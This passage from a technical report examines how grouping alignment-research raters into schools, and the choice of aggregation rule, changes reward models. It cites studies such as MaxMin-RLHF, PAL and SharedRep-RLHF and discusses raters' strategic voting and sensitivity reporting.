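| Latent class, with fractional weights | 0.09% | 84% | 35% |
| Grade of membership, best single share (*g* = 0.61) | 0.4% | 63% | 54% |
| Separate share for each kind of paper | 35% | 90% | 90% |

Part of the improvement comes from choosing the shares after seeing the votes, so the analyst should test them on later ratings. In *MiCRo* (2025), a related model for comparisons, the mix of groups depends on the prompt, which for research would be the research question. The model assigns each comparison, rather than each person, to a group, so an analyst would have to add a rater-specific component.

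Partial membership can be hard to establish. In *When Is Membership Graded?*, Dharmawan and Chin (2026) studied a model with one measurement per person and two types whose averages were six standard deviations apart. When people's membership shares were spread fairly widely between the types, no test could reliably distinguish partial from single membership with fewer than about 2,600 people. When more people were near the middle, the minimum was about 77,000. Alignment raters give many votes each, so these thresholds don't carry over directly. But the choice of prior could easily decide the result on a small panel. Dharmawan and Chin simulated 100 datasets with partial membership, analyzed them using the default priors of a published software package, and found single membership every time.

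### Positions and personal rewards

An analyst can also give each rater a position on an axis instead of memberships. In a simple model, the probability that rater *i* approves paper *j* is σ(*c*ⱼ + *a*ⱼθᵢ), where θᵢ is the rater's position, *c*ⱼ is the paper's general appeal, and *a*ⱼ is positive for experiments and negative for theoretical arguments. This suits raters in the middle but not a rater with two standards, because any position that makes them more favourable to experiments makes them less favourable to theory.

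Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, combine positions with partial membership. Each person has an ideal point, which is a weighted average of a few prototypes, and prefers whichever output is closer to it:

P(rater prefers A to B) = *h*(distance² from B to the ideal point − distance² from A to the ideal point)

The function *h* rises with the difference and equals one half when the distances are equal. Suppose a theoretical paper is at −1, an experiment at +1 and a paper that combines them at 0. If *h* is the logistic function, a rater whose ideal point is 0 chooses at random between the theoretical paper and the experiment, but prefers the combined paper to either of them 73% of the time. An indifferent rater would choose at random in every case, so including some combined papers helps to distinguish a middle position from indifference. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point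 change with the prompt, so what a rater looks for could depend on the research question.

The most flexible option is to learn a separate reward for each rater, but training an independent model on each person's ratings is risky when each person has rated few items. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) found this with judgements of offensive tweets in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*. Separate output layers for each annotator scored 61.9 on a 100-point measure of accuracy for individual annotators, while a model trained on majority labels scored 66.8 and a shared model with one learned vector per annotator scored 69.7.

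*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses a transformer to infer a new person's reward from a few example choices, without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei prove that a simplified transformer can remain wrong about some people even with unlimited choices between two options, because a choice doesn't record how strong the preference was. This is a limit of that design, since Chidambaram and colleagues showed that enough varied comparisons can reveal one person's weights.

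Sun and colleagues add response times, on the theory that people decide slowly when two options are nearly tied. They tested the model in an experiment where 42 people chose between foods, giving it 16 example choices from people unlike those in its training data. Response times raised its accuracy for these people from 63.1% to 70.5%. For research papers, response time would mostly measure reading speed, so asking raters how strongly they prefer one paper over another would be more practical.

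### Do personal rewards improve predictions?

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether personal rewards predict choices better than a shared one. Their model writes each person's reward as

personal reward = shared reward + personal deviation

They could therefore set the deviations to zero and see how much accuracy fell. They used simulated people with opposed tastes, real chatbot answers with an artificial preference added, and real choices from 200 people in Community Alignment, the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

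| Data | Shared reward | Personal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 52% | 91% |
| Real answers, artificial preferences | 57% | 88% |
| Real choices | 67% | 67% |

On the real choices, the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, even though half of the people made 225 or more comparisons. Adapting the model to a new person never beat using the shared reward, and with only five comparisons it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The method can evidently find strong differences, but Eldagla and colleagues caution that it could miss differences that are weaker or that the model represents in another way.

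PAL also improved accuracy much more for artificial groups than for real raters. When Chen and colleagues added colour filters to images to create two groups with opposed tastes, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single reward. On real choices between summaries, going from one prototype to five raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%.

They suggest that the way researchers collected the summary data removed much of the disagreement. The annotators followed a strict rubric, and the researchers kept only annotators who agreed with them often enough. A developer who wants to find schools should therefore not train alignment raters on a common rubric first or dismiss those who disagree.

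None of this evidence comes from alignment raters, who may differ from one another more than people choosing between chatbot answers do. Still, a developer should start with a shared reward and add personal deviations only if they improve predictions of held-out ratings. The model should shrink these deviations towards zero for raters with few ratings.

### How much weight straddling raters should get

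The best argument for giving extra weight to raters who fit both schools is that some of them can compare different kinds of research fairly. An X rater will usually pick an experiment over a theoretical argument, and a Y rater will usually do the opposite, even if the other paper is better of its kind. A rater who applies both schools' standards has less reason to favour either kind, so their choice is better evidence of the two papers' quality.

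One argument against giving these raters extra weight is that a rater can fall between the schools without understanding either. *Mixed membership estimation for categorical data with weighted responses* (2023) describes a neutral respondent to a political survey as partly liberal and partly conservative, but a neutral answer could equally come from someone with no opinion. Extra weight for such raters adds noise. If one member of a panel of 12 votes at random and has triple weight, 21% of the vote is random. Extra weight also gives raters a reason to appear balanced, for instance by approving a few papers they think are bad.

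A developer can test whether a rater who fits more than one school judges well by giving them a mix of sound papers and copies with deliberate errors. Suppose the test has ten flawed papers and the rater must reject at least eight. Someone who votes at random would pass about 5% of the time, and someone with an 80% chance of catching each error would pass about 68% of the time. The rater must also approve most of the sound papers, since anyone who rejects everything would catch every error. The flawed papers should include both experiments and theoretical arguments, because a rater may be competent at judging only one.

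Until raters have taken such a test, weighting them equally is the safest default. The analyst can leave out raters who fit more than one school when estimating each school's standard, because they would blur the differences between schools, and then count each of them as an individual. The analyst should talk to inconsistent raters first, because they may have misunderstood the form. Raters who pass the test could get more weight in comparisons between different kinds of research, where their judgement is most useful, but not in other comparisons.

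This approach makes sense only if few raters straddle schools. If a third of the panel is in the middle, as a large group of the economists were, the schools are probably a poor description, and the analyst should go back to a single axis.

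## How the grouping changes which research is rewarded

After the analyst groups the raters, the developer needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the groups' scores for a paper into one reward. Under some common rules, regrouping the raters can change which paper gets the highest reward even if every rating stays the same.

### The same votes under different groupings

The example panel has seven X raters, who favour experiments like paper P, and five Y raters, who favour theoretical arguments like paper Q. The table gives each paper's expected reward, calculated from the raters' chances of approving it. In the fourth row, a model has wrongly split X into two schools with identical approval rates.

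| Rule and grouping | P | Q | R | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 raters | 0.608 | 0.55 | 0.42 | P |
| Equal-weight average of groups, by employer | 0.608 | 0.55 | 0.42 | P |
| Equal-weight average of groups, by standard | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.42 | Q |
| Equal-weight average of groups, by standard, X split in two | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.42 | P |
| Minimum across groups, by employer | 0.433 | 0.40 | 0.42 | P |
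| Minimum across groups, by standard | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.42 | R |

Researchers still use both group-based rules. For example, *APPA* (2026), which presents a method for training a model on several groups' preferences, reports the equal-weight average and the minimum of the groups' scores.

The averages differ only in the weight they give standard X. If X's weight is *w*, P scores 0.2 + 0.7*w* and Q scores 0.9 − 0.6*w*, so P leads when *w* is above 54%. Pooling the raters gives X a weight of 58%, because seven of the 12 raters hold it. Grouping by employer leaves that weight unchanged, because the two employers have six raters each. Grouping by standard cuts it to 50%, which puts Q ahead. Splitting X's raters into two groups raises it to 67%, because each group then counts as much as all of Y's raters together.

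Misclassifying one rater can also reverse the result. If the model puts one X rater in Y's group, X's share of the weight returns to 58% and P leads again, just as when an X rater falsely claims to hold Y.

The minimum changes for a different reason, which is that averaging within mixed groups hides opposition. Raters at Lab A approve P 78% of the time and those at Institute B 43%, because both employ some X raters. Sorting the same people by standard gives 90% and 20%, so the minimum falls from 43% to 20%. Splitting a school into identical halves doesn't affect the minimum, but splitting it into parts that differ can lower it and never raise it, since at least one part must score at or below the school's average. If every rater became a separate school, the least favourable rater would decide each paper's reward.

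Chance also lowers the minimum. Both schools approve R 42% of the time, but in any single vote by seven X raters and five Y raters, one school will usually approve at a lower rate than the other by chance. The expected minimum for R is therefore only 0.30, about the same as for Q. A developer who uses this rule should apply it to approval rates estimated from many similar papers, not to the votes on one paper.

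Some rules lie between the average and the minimum. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a family of them in which lowering a parameter, ρ, gives the worst-off group more protection. The power mean is a standard rule of this type. With X and Y weighted equally, it ranks Q first when ρ is −1 and R first when ρ is −2. The paper proves that when ρ is low enough, weighted and unweighted versions of the rule choose the same outcome. Changing the schools' weights would then make no difference, but adding or removing a school still could.

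### Why the pooled average ignores the grouping

The pooled average gives each of the twelve raters the same weight, regardless of group. A developer who averages within groups first gets the same result by weighting each group by its size. If the developer instead gives equal weight to groups of unequal size, each rater in a smaller group counts for more than each rater in a larger one.

Choosing groups to change a result is a form of gerrymandering, which economists have studied in elections. *Consistent representative democracy* (Chambers, 2008) calls a rule immune if it gives the same result whether people vote directly or through groups. *An axiomatic theory of political representation* (Chambers, 2009) considers yes-or-no votes under rules that respect unanimity and treat all voters alike. Such a rule is immune only if its outcome depends solely on the proportion voting each way, and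 either stays the same as this proportion changes or is different for every proportion. An average approval rate passes this test, but a majority verdict fails because 51% and 99% approval give the same verdict.

Bervoets and Merlin (2010), in *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*, find that, with very few exceptions, designers can manipulate two-step elections by choosing the groups. A developer who wants a rule that protects small schools should therefore expect its results to depend on how the analyst groups the raters.

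### Balancing each paper or the whole output

Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in output. Under the usual training objective, a paper's frequency after training is proportional to its starting frequency times e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the AI system starts by writing equal numbers of papers like P, Q and R, and β is 0.05. Training on the pooled average gives 75% papers like P and 23% like Q. Training on the average that weights each standard equally gives 26% like P and 72% like Q. If β is 0.01, training on the pooled average gives almost only papers like P.

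With β at 0.05, training on the minimum by standard produces a system in which 91% of papers are like R, which neither school likes much. This happens because the minimum is applied to each paper separately. A developer can instead apply it to the system's whole output, so that a paper one school dislikes is acceptable if other papers make up for it. The table compares possible aims without the penalty.

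| Aim | Experiments like P | Theory like Q | X approves | Y approves | All raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pooled average | 100% | 0% | 90% | 20% | 61% |
| Highest equal-weight average by standard | 0% | 100% | 30% | 90% | 55% |
| Each school's favourite in proportion to its size | 58% | 42% | 65% | 49% | 58% |
| Highest approval in the worst-off school | 46% | 54% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

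When the pooled average determines which research is rewarded, Y raters reject four in five of the resulting papers. A mixed output gives them many more papers they approve of and lowers average approval by only about three percentage points.

Grouping by employer also gives 46% experiments under the last aim, because at this mixture X and Y raters approve equally often, and so any group made up of them approves at the same rate. This result depends on the panel. If one employer had three X raters and two Y raters, and the other had four X raters and three Y raters, both groups would prefer experiments overall and the rule would choose only experiments.

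*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) is based on the principle that a group's influence should be proportional to its share of the population. It also proposes a limit on how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and this limit rises with the group's share. Splitting a school into identical halves wouldn't increase its total influence, because the halves' shares add up to the original share.

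### Experiments with MaxMin-RLHF

Several experiments have measured how much worse a minority fares under a single reward. None used ratings of alignment research, and most of the preferences came from simulated users.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, made an early case against training one reward model on everyone's choices. They prove a lower limit on how far its parameters must be from those of a group's own reward:

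distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4*D*)

Here η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and *D* caps the size of the features the model uses to describe an output. The limit is higher for smaller groups. With only two groups, ε is the same for both, so in the example panel the limit is 1.4 times as high for Y as for X. A second theorem turns the distance into a loss of reward after training.

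The theorems show that a single reward must fail groups with distinctive preferences. But any single AI system, even one trained by MaxMin-RLHF, would disappoint at least one of two opposed schools. The theorems don't resolve the main question, which is how much to disappoint each school.

MaxMin-RLHF first infers groups with hard EM. In each round of training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current system and updates the system to raise that group's reward. It therefore balances the groups' rewards across all the system's answers rather than within each answer.

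In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. But a review can easily be both, so this test provides little evidence about schools that want incompatible things.

The larger test used a model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated users with opposed preferences. The 60 users were split evenly between two groups. EM put all of them in the right group by the fourth iteration, but the researchers had set the number of groups to two in advance. The table shows results for one of three datasets. Accuracy is how often the single reward model predicted a group's choices, and the win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by the group's preferences, favoured the trained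 system over the original.

| Training | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, equal groups | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, A outnumbers B 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

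Most of the minority's loss of accuracy occurred as the groups went from equal sizes to a ratio of 2 to 1. The example panel's 7 to 5 split falls within this range, so even a fairly large minority school might lose a lot of accuracy under a single reward.

The win rates are weaker evidence. They come from 50 prompts, so each has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Chakraborty and colleagues also describe running EM on equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with a single reward trained on equal groups. In this comparison, MaxMin-RLHF raised group B's win rate by eight points, but it raised the win rates of the corresponding groups in the other two datasets by only two and three points.

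Shirali and colleagues identify a more basic problem with the minimum. Comparisons can be used to estimate the differences between a group's rewards, but not their level. Suppose group X gives P, Q and R rewards of 2, 0 and 1, and group Y gives them 0, 4 and 1. The minimum is highest for R. Adding 10 to all of X's rewards fits the comparisons equally well, but Y's rewards are then always the minimum, and Q wins. The researchers prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus a constant, always avoids this problem.

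Approval rates have a fixed zero, so they don't have this problem, but a harsh school will tend to give the lowest rate on every paper. In both cases, the developer can measure how much each school's reward improves on a common baseline, such as the papers the AI system wrote before training. Chidambaram and colleagues used a related solution, minimising each group's loss relative to a model trained for that group alone.

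### When a school has few ratings

MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward only from that group's choices. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) points out that this wastes information, because groups usually have some preferences in common. Its method uses everyone's choices to learn a small set of shared traits, then learns how much weight each group gives to each trait. For example, X and Y might both value sound statistics but disagree about whether a paper needs an experiment on a real model. The reward model could then learn to recognize sound statistics from both groups' choices instead of relying on Y's five raters alone.

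The researchers tested this on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short ones, while the minority cared mostly that they were positive but also liked them short. For the mathematics problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority preferred detailed, step-by-step ones. The table shows the minority's average score.

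| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the true rewards gave 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics, so both methods fell well short. Sharing helped most when the minority was very small, but it made the mathematics results worse with minorities of 15% and 20%. MaxMin-RLHF did better in mathematics with a 1% minority than with a 5% minority. More data from the minority shouldn't hurt, so differences between training runs may explain some of the results.

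Mukherjee and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for sharing. With sharing, their upper limit on the error in a group's reward shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whereas with MaxMin-RLHF it shrinks only as the group's own data grow. The limit for sharing looks too optimistic, because a group's weights can be learned only from its own choices. They also calculate that the number of choices needed to identify the worst-off group can grow with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how clearly that group stands out, so halving Δ could require 16 times as many choices.

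A minority school on an alignment panel would probably have a larger share of the ratings than these minorities had, but far fewer ratings in total. Sharing traits is therefore worth testing, especially because two schools of alignment researchers are likely to agree about many basic flaws. But the experiments assumed that the developer knew everyone's group, so they don't show how well sharing works when a model has put some raters in the wrong school.

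### What knowing the schools buys

A developer could avoid drawing groups by training one reward model on pooled comparisons. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, a model trained on anonymous comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda count, the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the output to a randomly chosen alternative. It can't learn the average reward, and its ranking depends on which alternatives were in the data. The researchers estimated rewards from 1,519 opinion-poll questions and found that changing the mix of alternatives could change the ranking for 306 of them. In an alignment panel, adding many weak experiments to the comparisons could likewise change how a theoretical paper ranks against a strong experiment.

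If the developer knows the schools and gets a vote from each on every pair of papers, there is a way to recover the average. Suppose X scores an experiment two points above a theoretical paper, and Y scores it four points below. One rater from each school compares the two. X's odds of choosing the experiment are *e*² and Y's are *e*⁻⁴. Multiplying them gives the odds that both choose the experiment instead of both choosing the theoretical paper:

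*e*² × *e*⁻⁴ = *e*⁻²

The exponent is the sum of the two schools' gaps, so we can calculate the average gap from unanimous votes. In this example, the raters agree on only 13% of votes, so the method discards the other 87%. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of rater, every method in a broad class that trains the AI system directly on the votes must discard disagreements to recover the average. Learning a reward model for each type and averaging the results uses all the data.

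The unanimous-vote method was tested by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on chatbot conversations, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Success meant ranking two answers in the same order as the true average reward.

| Training data | Reward model | AI system trained directly |
|---|---|---|
| One vote from a random, unidentified type | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous votes from all three types | 93.9% | 71.7% |

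Knowing the types therefore added about four percentage points. Unanimity was easy to get in the experiment because the researchers resampled the simulated users' votes until all three types agreed. A developer can't ask experts to keep voting until they agree, so the gain would probably be much harder to achieve with a real panel.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a method for estimating the average preference without identifying groups. The method replaces the usual training loss with one that focuses on which output people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. In simulations, this reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. According to a later summary of the paper, the method also predicted preferences better than several methods that model groups explicitly.

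Anonymous comparisons are provably insufficient in general, so the method has to rely on assumptions about how preferences vary. Those assumptions could fail on an alignment panel, because an experiment can win most votes even though a minority dislikes it so strongly that it has the lower average reward. A method based only on which paper usually wins would then choose the experiment. The method is still useful as a comparison. If it ranks papers in the same order as the average of the schools' rewards, the developer has less reason to worry about the grouping.

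### Raters who know the rule

Raters who want the AI system to do more of their preferred research may vote strategically, most obviously by exaggerating their ratings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that people who label data care about how the final AI system behaves, not just about the reward model's accuracy. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes a result from the 1970s that, under every reasonable voting rule, voters can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

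Raters can help their side's papers by exaggerating even when scores are pooled averages. If the five Y raters approve every paper like Q and reject every paper like P, while the X raters vote honestly, Q scores 0.592 and P scores 0.525. If the X raters exaggerate in the same way, P leads again, but the votes no longer show any rater's doubts about papers from their own side.

Rules that use inferred schools create other opportunities:

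- **Splitting a school.** Under an equal-weight average, X raters gain if the model divides them in two. They could agree that three of them will approve every paper like R and four will reject every one, while all of them keep voting honestly on experiments and theory. If the model infers two schools, X gets two thirds of the weight.
- **Joining another school.** An X rater could vote like a Y rater until the model assigns them to Y, then vote for experiments until the next refit. This costs them several votes for papers they dislike.
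- **Using a veto.** Under the paper-by-paper minimum, the Y raters could reject everything except papers like Q. The minimum for P and R falls to zero, and Q wins with 0.30.

Declared affiliations make splitting and joining easier, since raters can relabel themselves without casting a dishonest vote. If the form allows free text, three X raters can invent a new school. Employers are harder to fake, but an organisation could divide its raters between two legal entities.

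Raters can distort a system that infers their viewpoints from their ratings. Community Notes, which X uses to add context to misleading posts, estimates each rater's leniency and viewpoint this way, and publishes notes that raters with different viewpoints find helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the real algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down notes they thought were helpful, the algorithm published no helpful notes, even though these raters didn't coordinate. A filter removed most of them when they were few, but at about 12% they shifted the consensus that the filter relied on.

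Even honest raters caused more than 80% of helpful notes to go unpublished when they varied greatly in leniency. This is another reason to correct for leniency before using inferred schools.

One proposed defence, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), estimates how strongly each rater responds to quality after accounting for ideology, and gives more influence to those who respond more strongly. In tests that added simulated attacks to real data, the method substantially reduced the attackers' effect on the notes they targeted. But the quality estimates come from the ratings themselves, so on an alignment panel it could reduce the influence of a rater who notices a flaw that everyone else misses.

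A small panel of experts differs greatly from a social network, and there appears to be no evidence that alignment raters vote strategically. But they have a motive, because many of them think it matters a great deal which research gets done. Keeping the rule secret would make strategic voting harder, but a developer can't count on it staying secret, and secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking the reward. Weighting schools by size is a more reliable defence, since raters then gain nothing by splitting a school into identical parts. Including papers with deliberate errors would also help identify raters who approve every paper of one kind.

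### Reporting how much the grouping matters

Developers should report how the rewards depend on the grouping, much as Gelauff advises organisers of Polis consultations to reanalyse the votes after a consultation closes and state their priorities. A sensitivity report for an alignment panel could follow these steps:

1. **List the defensible groupings before calculating any rewards.** The list should include the whole panel as one group, employers, self-described schools, and every inferred grouping that passed the stability checks. If two numbers of schools fit about equally well, both belong on the list. The false split of X doesn't, because its halves vote identically.
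2. **Calculate every paper's reward under each grouping.** The developer should do this separately for each aggregation rule under consideration. The choice of rule is a judgement about fairness, while the choice of grouping is partly a question of evidence.
3. **Flag every pair of papers whose order changes.** Resampling the votes shows which changes could easily be due to chance.
4. **Publish each group's size, weight and score for each paper.** Readers can then try other rules themselves.

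The list should include both declared and inferred groups because the two can be unrelated. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) inferred clusters from annotators' behaviour and found no significant association between those clusters and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country.

For the example panel, the report would show which paper in each pair gets the higher reward:

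| Pair | Equal-weight average, by employer | Equal-weight average, by standard | Minimum, by employer | Minimum, by standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | P | Q | P | Q |
| P and R | P | P | P | R |
| Q and R | Q | Q | R | R |

The grouping changes the order of one in three pairs of papers under the average and two in three under the minimum. The developer can leave flagged pairs out of the reward model's training data or ask more raters to judge them. If the pairs are left out, the reward model will still score both papers in each pair based on the remaining data, so leaving them out doesn't make the reward neutral.

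If most of the flagged pairs compare an experiment with a theoretical argument, more votes may not resolve them, because the schools disagree about what kind of research the AI system should do. The developer could then decide openly how much of each kind it wants, and use the raters' scores only to rank research within each kind.
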